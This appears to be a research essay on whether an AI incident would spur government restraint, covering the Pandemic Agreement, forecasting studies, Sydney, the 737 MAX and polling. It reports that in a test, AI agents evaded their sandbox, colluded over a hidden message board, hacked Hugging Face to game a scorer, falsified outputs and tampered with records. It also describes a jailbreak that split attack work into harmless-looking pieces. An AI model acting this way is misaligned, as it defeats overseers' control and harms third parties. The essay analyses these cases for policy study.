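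The main international response is the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, adopted it on May 20, 2025. But no country can sign or ratify it yet, because countries must first finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and treatments that result from them, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

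The annex has held up the agreement ever since. Poorer countries fear having to hand over samples and genetic data with no guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines, while richer countries want anonymous access to the data, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Meetings in July and September 2026 ended without consensus. After the September meeting, Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. In November the member states said they aimed to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Even if they succeed, the first signature will come more than seven years after the outbreak.

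### How far the replies to Soares go

When Covid struck in 2020, governments shut down large parts of their own economies within weeks and accepted huge losses. This weakens Soares's argument that commercial interests would make AI much harder to restrain. But Covid was already killing people, and warning shots matter only if they lead people to act against a later and larger danger. On that point Covid supports Soares, because governments spent enormous sums on the emergency but little on preparedness, and the preparedness money was easy to cut.

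Another reply is that Covid was never a clear warning about laboratories, because scientists still disagree about whether research had anything to do with it. A proven leak might have led to a ban within months. The supplement argues that even a remote chance that such work had killed millions of people should have been enough to stop the riskiest experiments. That may be so, but it doesn't show how governments would have responded to proof. Covid is therefore good evidence that an incident brings little restraint when its cause is disputed, but poor evidence of what would happen if the cause were clear. How reassuring this is depends on whether people would agree on what caused an AI incident.

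Frontier AI also has few developers, and they depend on a narrow supply of advanced chips, so a government that wanted restraint would have few targets. Yudkowsky, whom one commenter quoted in reply to Soares's critics, accepted that the narrow chip supply might make AI easier to control, as the difficulty of obtaining uranium did for nuclear weapons. But he pointed out that nuclear bombs, unlike AI, don't produce "streams of gold" for their owners before suddenly destroying the world. According to the supplement, very few researchers do dangerous gain-of-function work either, and this did not lead to a ban. Having few targets makes a rule easier to enforce, but after Covid governments did not decide to adopt one. AI companies are also far richer than a few virologists and could resist regulation much more strongly.

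Their small number may matter more for voluntary restraint. One commenter suggested that a warning shot could persuade the leading laboratories to slow down without any change in policy, which might give safety researchers a couple of extra years. Soares's test was about governments, so it doesn't address this possibility.

Several readers thought Soares was drawing too much from one case. One listed occasions when governments had taken sensible or at least strong action, including repairing computer systems before the year 2000 and the Nunn-Lugar program, which helped secure the former Soviet Union's weapons. Another argued that a government can handle a hard problem well and an easier one badly, and put the chance of sane government behavior on AI at perhaps 10%. Others questioned whether anyone had made the "valiant effort" that Soares described, since nobody in the discussion had listed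 any campaigns. One commenter said that activists in other fields commonly allow six to ten years for a major reform. By that standard, Soares gave his verdict early, and the American funding pause of 2025 came at about the expected time.

Soares also anticipated the reply that sensible advisers would be more senior by the next crisis. He had some sympathy for it, but asked why those advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than they had been in 2021.

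Much of this disagreement comes from different views of how good the response must be. Another commenter, defending Soares, explained that Soares considers AGI a much harder problem than any that governments have solved, so they would have to perform better than any government in history. By that standard, the successful repairs before 2000 are almost irrelevant. Someone who thinks a crude limit on a few companies would reduce the risk needs much less from governments, and can find the same record more encouraging.

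### What would move people who doubt the danger

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, offers some evidence about how people who doubt the danger would respond to a warning. It brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The concerned participants were experts recommended by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in effective altruism. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization by 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 25%. After weeks of argument, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

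The researchers also asked what participants would believe if certain events happened by 2030. In one, METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group concludes that the best systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The researchers asked this question twice, once for a forecast that took about ten minutes and once for one that took about an hour. The table gives the skeptics' median answers.

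| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find replication and shutdown avoidance (one hour) | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| The same event (ten minutes) | 1% | 0.25% | 0.15% |
| A warning shot | 3% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Two AI disasters with large and rising death tolls (one hour) | 0.25% | 1.30% | 0.10% |
| The same event (ten minutes) | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
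| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1.00% | 0.02% |

The first row shows a tenfold increase, but the skeptics are still at only 1%, far below the concerned group. The second row shows a much smaller increase for the same event, so the exact figures are not very reliable. The group also had only 11 people, so one or two different answers could move a median.

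These changes are small partly because of arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who now says 0.1% can't also expect more than a 10% chance of moving to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. But they can expect a bigger change after an event they consider very unlikely. A skeptic who gave the finding about replication a 1% chance could consistently have said that it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 5%, but the median skeptic expected a much smaller change.

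A skeptic can put the risk at 1% and still take it seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk," and another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance that 60% of humanity would die was 1% or 25%. The estimates also allow for how people would respond. One skeptic expected the finding about replication to lead humans to increase their safety efforts, which would lower the chance of catastrophe. Participants weren't asked whether they would support restraint, and a voter who put the risk at 1% might well support it.

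People might dispute whether the event in the first row had happened. A reader of the summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, asked whether a system would qualify if it only started new copies of itself when someone shut one down, or whether it would have to break into secure private computing clusters, which would be much harder. Skeptics could accept that a system had done the easier of the two and still say they saw no reason to worry.

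Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because participants would take such a change as a sign that surprising new information had emerged, though the researchers can't rule out that participants would simply defer to their peers. Either way, an incident might influence skeptics more by persuading a few people they trust than by frightening the skeptics directly.

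## Whether people would agree on the cause

After Covid-19, governments did little to restrain risky virus research, partly because nobody could show that research had caused the pandemic. Disagreement about the cause could also limit the response to an AI incident. Even if everyone knew that AI was involved and accepted the same facts, they could still disagree about what went wrong.

### Sydney

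In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened several users, and in one long conversation it told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft limited the length of conversations and adjusted the system, and this behavior mostly stopped.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that the response to Sydney, Bing's chatbot, shows why there will be no warning shots. Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation." Some people thought they had seen an AI system turn on its users, while Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing at the time, treated the same behavior as a bug that was easy to patch. Gwern expects that people will almost always be able to dismiss early failures this way, because a system too weak to do harm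 looks incompetent or even adorable when it tries. Adults laugh when a small child coldly threatens to kill them, but only because they know what children normally grow into. People who say they will worry once there is a warning shot are therefore committing to very little, since they can treat almost any early failure as a bug.

Gwern defines a warning shot as an incident in which nothing bad happens, so the argument applies less well to an incident that does real damage. In Gwern's argument, the people responsible also have every reason to play the incident down. An incident in July 2026 differed from Sydney on both counts. AI agents broke into a real company, and their own developer called it a "warning shot".

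### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full capabilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but the agents found ways to leave one another messages and get online, and some broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

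The public's picture of the incident changed twice in six weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, but staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation | Nothing |
| July 11–13 | The main attack on Hugging Face took place | Nothing |
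| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | An unknown attacker had used AI agents |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data | No change |
| July 19–20 | An alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible | No change |
| July 21 | OpenAI admitted responsibility | OpenAI's models had escaped a test to steal the answers |
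| August 26 | OpenAI published its findings, as did METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI risk | Most of the attacking agents had been after something else |

For five days, the incident looked like misuse. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it did not know which model the attacker had used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. Both guesses implied a human attacker who had chosen the target. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

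If OpenAI had kept quiet, the public might still believe a criminal was behind the attack. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, points out in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that both companies disclosed the incident voluntarily. No existing policy on advanced AI would have required them to tell the public, or even the government.

The account of the agents' motive also changed. In July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a general method for producing the answers, worked out within about four hours of starting to cooperate. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents expected an automatic scorer to reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. About 1,200 agents used the message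 board and 700 joined the attack, most commonly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI gave several causes. During training, some agents had earned rewards by cheating in similar ways, which may have taught them to do it again. The test's 898 tasks also included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Other causes had more to do with the company. OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' written reasoning was not running during these tests, and OpenAI believes that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The staff who noticed the message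 board in May had not made its importance clear to those who handled a related security problem in early July.

Someone could accept all of this and blame either the agents' behavior or the company's carelessness. The independent evidence covers only the agents' behavior. Under their agreement with OpenAI, METR and Redwood studied how the agents behaved and reasoned, almost entirely between July 7 and 13. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the quality of its internal investigation, so the public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's account of those.

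### Loss of control or negligence

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety testing company Apollo Research, considers the break-in a reason to take loss of control seriously. He told Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, that no human was directing the agents and that they caused harm nobody intended. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, went further, writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (2026). She was struck by the scale of the agents' cooperation and by the agents that ended their own runs early to gather information for the rest. She fears that a similar group could soon establish itself secretly inside an AI company and recruit more capable models as the company builds them.

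*Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recounts that Buck Shlegeris of Redwood suspected OpenAI had not trained some of the models to behave well, in which case the incident would not show that such training fails. He worried that people who claimed it did would look foolish when more evidence came out. A later finding suggests that ordinary safeguards matter a great deal. When OpenAI repeated the test with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring about the products people use today, but less so about the unreleased models that companies run internally without the same protections.

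The legal scholar Kate Klonick blames OpenAI. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026), she argues that the models escaped "because someone left the door open." She quotes the security specialist Dan Guido, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off." Timnit Gebru, director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, complained that talk of rogue models had distracted the press from what OpenAI did. She had expected someone to go to prison, according to The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026).

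Klonick wants companies to report incidents, submit to independent audits of how they contain and test their models, meet security standards for internal tests, and be liable for harm to third parties. None of these measures requires anyone to believe that AI might take over. She is wary of laws that would require companies to build an emergency shutdown, because she thinks passing them would mean accepting OpenAI's description of an overpowering machine and would do little about careless management. Her remedies would restrain AI companies, but a company that passed its audits could keep building more capable systems.

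The evidence for negligence is strong, since OpenAI missed warnings for weeks. But OpenAI had tested the enclosure, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws, so the image of an open door understates what they did. Other companies' experience also makes it harder to blame everything on one careless firm. Ethan Perez, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on making models behave as intended, said no lab has a robust solution to these problems. In a recent UK AI Security Institute study of cyber evaluations, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time.

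Casey Newton argues in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) that AI companies can be responsible for what their models do without fully controlling them. He is surely right, but the two explanations still compete for attention. A legislator with time for one bill has to decide whether it should make companies more careful or limit what they build.

### Publicity or ordinary security

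John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the affair "primarily a public-relations story" in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* (2026). He traces this publicity method to 2019, when OpenAI said that its model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full. On his account, a company that calls its technology dangerous is also telling investors that the technology is powerful. The article adds that hardly anyone cared about the intrusion when Hugging Face announced it, and that it became big news only when OpenAI gave its own version.

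OpenAI is very unlikely to have staged the break-in. As Newton notes, its models attacked a partner, it failed to notice for days, and the police became involved. OpenAI also paused training, which would be an expensive step to take for publicity. Klonick makes the more plausible claim that OpenAI didn't plan the incident but described it in a way that flattered its products. Even Hugging Face ended up in OpenAI's program for customers who use its models for cyber defense. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* (2026) found that most of the national press had adopted the framing in OpenAI's announcement.

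This suspicion weakens the hope that AI companies' warnings will make an incident more convincing. People who distrust the companies can see a dangerous incident as more advertising. Those who see it that way have no reason to support any restriction, and may even suspect that the companies want restrictions.

Others see a fairly ordinary security failure. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* (2026) recommends isolating anything that runs code and watching credentials closely, lessons it describes as "older than the headline." On this reading, the attacker was unusually fast and worked without human direction, but it used familiar methods.

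Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concluded from the attack that defenders need open models without the restrictions in leading commercial ones. When his staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, the safeguards blocked their requests, because studying an attack looks much like preparing one. They used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. The programmer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), thought the incident was the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was hurting security. Within a week of OpenAI's admission, the chipmaker Nvidia had launched an alliance of more than 40 organizations to promote open tools for defense.

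So a break-in that some people cited in favor of a ban on superintelligence also became an argument for giving more people access to powerful models. Scott Alexander, who wrote the *Highlights* post, thinks that Delangue's supporters exaggerated. The Chinese model helped explain the attack afterwards, but it did not fight it off or identify the culprit. Alexander also notes that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, benefits when they look good. Still, the commercial models did refuse to help, which is a real drawback of safeguards that can't distinguish defenders from attackers.

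Robert Trager, who works on AI governance at Oxford, expects governments to restrict open models with advanced hacking abilities anyway. He says they would then have to protect the people who lost access to those models, perhaps by providing AI defenses. The restrictions would limit who could use such systems but give governments a new reason to develop them.

OpenAI calling the incident a "warning shot" therefore settled much less than Gwern's argument might suggest. People who disagreed about almost everything else could agree that it was a warning because each had a different danger in mind. But the commentators quoted here all follow AI professionally, so polls are a better guide to what the wider public thought.

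### Why blame on misuse matters

If the public blames an incident on misuse, it will probably ask for measures against the people who misuse AI. A government can prosecute the attacker, make companies check who their customers are, and pay for better defenses. None of this requires anyone to stop developing more capable AI, which may even seem necessary for better defenses.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its model Claude to try to spy on about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing and divided the work into pieces that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few important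 decisions in each attack. A small number of the break-ins succeeded. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work.

Anthropic acted on its diagnosis by closing the accounts, informing the victims and the authorities, and improving its detection of such activity. It also asked why anyone should keep developing models that could be used this way, and answered that the same abilities make Claude valuable to defenders. This may well be true, but it turns an attack that used AI into a reason to build better AI. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that companies would reason this way after a biological attack.

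People also disagreed about whether Anthropic was telling the story honestly. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, responded by urgently demanding regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being played by people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical details others would need to check its claims. People disagreed about what the campaign meant even though it had a human culprit, a named AI system and a detailed account from the company that ran the system.

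The Hugging Face agents did similar things without anyone telling them to attack the company. The two kinds of incident can look almost the same to a victim, and only the AI company holds the records that distinguish them. A company whose system got out of control may therefore have a motive to describe the incident as misuse and the best chance of being believed.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in a public database of harm from AI. When companies did comment, they often blamed a user or another firm. The developer of a system that predicted sepsis badly, for example, pointed out that hospitals could adjust it themselves. Accountability was no more likely when everyone could identify the company. Demand for new laws seemed greatest after incidents in which neither the developer nor the user of the system was known, and 80% of those involved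 deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, video or audio. The database relies on press reports and is far from representative, so these findings suggest patterns to investigate but don't provide reliable rates.

The findings count against lc's expectation that having a company to blame would make restraint much more likely. They also suggest that blaming misuse can lead to laws against that misuse. In 2023, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that someone had circulated fake nude images of girls there. Parents organized, and in April 2025 New Jersey made it a crime to create or share deceptive deepfakes for harmful purposes. The law does not limit the development of more capable image generators.

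Fear of misuse has sometimes led to stronger measures. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, in April 2026, American officials worried about attacks on banks and other infrastructure. In June the government imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, its public version, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls two weeks later. This is a counterexample to the misuse objection if the objection is that people who worry about misuse will never restrict AI companies.

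But those controls restricted access to finished models. Toner argues that policies focused on product release don't address what companies do with their most advanced systems beforehand. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so rules designed to keep dangerous tools away from criminals would have done little to prevent it.

### A pandemic that nobody could trace to AI

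If someone did use AI to start a pandemic, investigators would have to show that the outbreak was not natural, find the person responsible, and prove that this person had used AI. They would then have to show that the AI's help had mattered. If the culprit were a trained biologist, an AI company could argue that the same information was in textbooks and that the attack would have happened anyway, and no laboratory test could settle whether that was true.

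The anthrax letters of 2001 show how hard even the earlier questions can be. The letters killed five people in the United States, and the attack was clearly deliberate, since the powder came in envelopes with threatening notes. The Federal Bureau of Investigation still took almost seven years to settle on Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a National Research Council panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. Investigators would have much less evidence in an outbreak that spread from person to person, with no envelope or note.

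A confession by the culprit could settle most of the disagreement over the cause, but it would probably come long after the outbreak, when governments had already decided what to do.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that the cause of a deadly disaster can take longer to become obvious than many people expect, even in an industry with expert investigators and detailed records.

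On October 29, 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea shortly after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had misreported the angle of the wings to the oncoming air, which led an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

The crash had other plausible explanations. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the European Union had banned it from its airspace for years. Mechanics had installed the faulty sensor shortly before the crash. The same aircraft had developed the same problem on a flight the day before, and that crew had switched off the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely. In early November Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, reminded pilots of this procedure. When Indonesian investigators published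 their first findings later that month, Boeing drew attention to the maintenance and the pilots' actions. In their final report a year later, the investigators listed nine contributing causes, covering the design and approval of MCAS, the airline's maintenance and the crew's response.

In December 2018, FAA analysts privately estimated that, without a fix, the worldwide 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or one every two or three years if that lifetime was 30 to 45 years. The agency let the aircraft keep flying because it expected the new instructions to pilots to reduce the risk while Boeing rewrote the software. The public learned of the estimate a year later, at a congressional hearing.

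On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the European Union followed on March 12. That evening the FAA still said it had no basis to ground it. The FAA did so on March 13, citing evidence from the wreckage and improved satellite data showing a flight path similar to Lion Air's. U.S. airlines could not fly passengers on the aircraft again until it passed a review that took about 20 months.

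The second crash was persuasive partly because it ruled out explanations specific to Lion Air. Ethiopian Airlines had a good reputation, and its pilots and mechanics had nothing to do with Lion Air's, but both flights used the same model of aircraft. Investigators could then compare physical evidence and recordings from both crashes.

The argument continued even after this. In 2022 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, complained that Ethiopia's final report had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. But regulators could act without a complete account of the cause, because they only had to accept that something about the aircraft was dangerous wherever it flew. The foreign regulators acted before they had proof of even that, and their decisions left the FAA increasingly isolated.

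### What would settle the cause of an AI incident

For AI, the nearest equivalent to the second crash would be a similar incident at another company that people couldn't explain away. Since July, Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during tests, Axios reported. These cases make it harder to treat the Hugging Face break-in as one company's mistake. But they also happened during testing, so people can still blame the way companies test their models. A stronger case would involve a system with all its normal safeguards, doing routine work unrelated to hacking.

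Investigators would also need a record they could trust. The Hugging Face investigation had better evidence than a flight recorder in one respect, because METR and Redwood received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. However, the agents had tried to tamper with records of what they did. More than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately false outputs, though the ones the investigators saw were tests that were easy to spot. The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to help read the transcripts. They said they could not rule out that it had misled them. A more capable AI system might be able to alter its own logs, which an aircraft cannot do to its flight recorder.

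Someone independent also has to examine the record. METR has called for companies to log incidents systematically and for outside researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026). A LessWrong commenter on METR and Redwood's findings, under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, wanted AI companies to give neutral investigators the kind of access the NTSB has, by law if necessary.

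Some evidence suggests this would help. Richards and colleagues note that most AI incidents leave behind only press reports, which rarely contain enough detail to show what failed. The first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian was an exception. Because it was a road accident, official investigators examined it and published their findings, and a researcher was later able to identify 24 sources of risk, from the technology to the company's organization.

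Even if investigators proved exactly why today's AI agents broke into a company, people could still disagree about whether a much more capable system would do something worse. The danger that worries people most about AI comes from systems that nobody has built yet. Regulators faced an easier question in 2019, after two 737 MAX planes had crashed. Every 737 MAX had the same software, so a third could clearly crash for the same reason.

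## Whether public opinion and votes would shift

An AI incident could make more people say they are worried, make the issue matter more to those who already were, or lead some of them to act. Pollsters often measure stated concern, but they ask less about salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act. Polls mostly don't capture mobilization, which is when concerned people vote on the issue, protest, organize or put pressure on officials. The three can change separately, since a voter can believe that AI might kill everyone and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices.

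### Stated concern before and after the break-in

The Hugging Face break-in became public in July 2026, so the most useful polls asked the same question before and after that month. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos asked American voters whether AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. In a six-day survey that ended on October 5, 62% said it could. According to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, that was roughly the same share as in August 2025. The two figures are comparable because both are for voters, while some other Reuters/Ipsos polls on AI cover all adults. But the earlier poll came eleven months before the break-in, and opinion could have fallen and recovered in between.

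Quinnipiac University's polls were closer together. Birnbaum (2026) reported in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* that 55% of adults in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. The figure was 53% in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published at the end of September. Concern rose sharply in the year before the break-in and then stopped rising.

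The closest thing to a monthly measure of public opinion on AI is a question Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March 2026. The share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, its highest level so far, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

| Question | Before the break-in became public | Afterwards |
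|---|---|---|
| AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | About 62%, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll, adults) | 44%, April 2025; 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos, adults) | Below 39% since March 2026 | 36%, August 2026; 39%, September 2026 |

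The rise in the last row could easily be chance. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives the September poll's margin of error as 3 percentage points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin on the change would be √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, because comparing two polls combines their errors. For the same reason, two polls of this size might not detect a real three-point rise, even though it would mean that about eight million more American adults had come to see AI as harmful.

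YouGov's figures show a larger change, but over a longer period. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov (2025) had already found this concern rising since March 2025, so the break-in can't explain the whole increase.

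Two other surveys provide baselines. In the last week of June 2026, 52% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited, up from 50% a year earlier. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about 1,300 adults a set of core questions in February and March, then asked a similar number the same questions between June 16 and July 19. The second round ended two days before OpenAI admitted that its own agents were responsible, so asking the questions again would give the center an unusually clean before-and-after comparison.

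### What steady polls can hide

These polls don't prove that the break-in had no effect. The whole country could see the news at the same time, so there is no comparison group of similar Americans who never heard about it. Without the break-in, concern might have fallen, for example because people were finding AI products more useful, and in that case steady poll numbers would hide a real effect.

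A rise would have been just as hard to interpret, because by the time of the September polls an Anthropic researcher had quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and the heads of leading AI companies had called for a slowdown. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of adults said they had followed the news of those calls. The break-in may have helped cause some of these later events, so part of any effect it had on opinion could have come through them.

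Researchers could learn more by having a random half of the participants read about the incident before answering. This experiment would measure the effect of reading one account, but not of living through weeks of coverage. Reinterviewing the same people would show who had changed their minds, but not why.

A yes-or-no question can also miss a change in how worried people are. Someone who was mildly worried in 2025 and badly frightened in October 2026 would give Reuters/Ipsos the same answer both times. And when 62% of voters already agree that AI could threaten humanity, there are fewer people left for an incident to persuade, and many of them have already heard and rejected the arguments.

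### Opinion after the Deepwater Horizon spill

A bigger incident can move opinion by far more than a poll's margin of error. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and oil poured into the sea until mid-July. In February 2010, Pew found that 63% of Americans favored allowing more offshore oil and gas drilling in US waters. By June, support had fallen to 44%. It was back at 57% by March 2011, reversing about two-thirds of the drop.

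This comparison has no control group either. Rising gasoline prices may have helped drilling recover its popularity by early 2011. But the 19-point fall in support during the worst oil spill in American history is much too large to be sampling error, and no other event that spring explains it nearly as well.

The spill was better suited to focusing public attention. Television showed oil gushing from the seabed for weeks, fishermen lost their income, and people knew that the well belonged to BP. Pew also asked about the activity that had caused the damage. The AI agents broke into computer servers, which few people could picture, and nobody was hurt. The AI polls in the table cover general dangers rather than whether companies should be allowed to train more capable models, so they might not show a change in what people would permit. The steady AI polls are therefore weak evidence that nothing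 could move the public, and better evidence that a break-in without visible victims didn't move it much.

Even the spill didn't decide the next election. In November 2010, after a campaign dominated by the economy, voters gave control of the House to the Republicans, who were generally friendlier to drilling than the Democrats. Voters could dislike offshore drilling more than they had in February and still choose a candidate for other reasons.

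### What people fear and what they want done

Most Americans already say they want AI companies to slow down. In late September, 64% told the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, that AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Some 86% favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

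These answers suggest that a government proposing restraint would not face a hostile public. They are little help in explaining how the public came to hold these views, because all three surveys came after July and none of these results can be compared with an earlier result for the same question. Respondents also gave up nothing by answering as they did, and a poll that mentioned a likely downside, such as lower economic growth, might well find less support. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll did ask about one tradeoff, and 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, while 23% preferred staying ahead.

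The public worries more about people misusing AI than about autonomous systems like the one that broke into Hugging Face. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but when asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a poll taken from September 16 to 18. Most Americans worried that AI models would harm people on their own, but even more worried about people using the models to do harm.

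This was two months after OpenAI admitted that no human attacker was involved. The break-in may have led some people to take loss of control more seriously, but it did not make loss of control the public's main fear.

Jobs worry more people than either misuse or loss of control. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters called AI a threat to American workers, while 74% said the same of competition from foreign workers and 60% of illegal immigration. A rogue-agent incident therefore has to compete for attention with a danger that voters find easier to imagine in their own lives.

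Concern about AI is also becoming more partisan. Liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to worry about AI ending humanity in 2023, but by 2026 the gap was 17 points. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats described the risks of AI as very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. This may be partly because a Republican president strongly supports the industry. If so, a future incident might alarm one party and leave the other looking for reasons to dismiss it, much as Congress divided over the origin of Covid-19.

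Voters are not yet fully divided by party on AI regulation. In October, 61% of Republican voters and 80% of Democrats supported stricter regulation. Gallup (2026) found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%. Gallup asks this question once a year, so the results can't show exactly when trust fell, but support for the industry is weakening even where it was strongest.

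### How much the issue matters to voters

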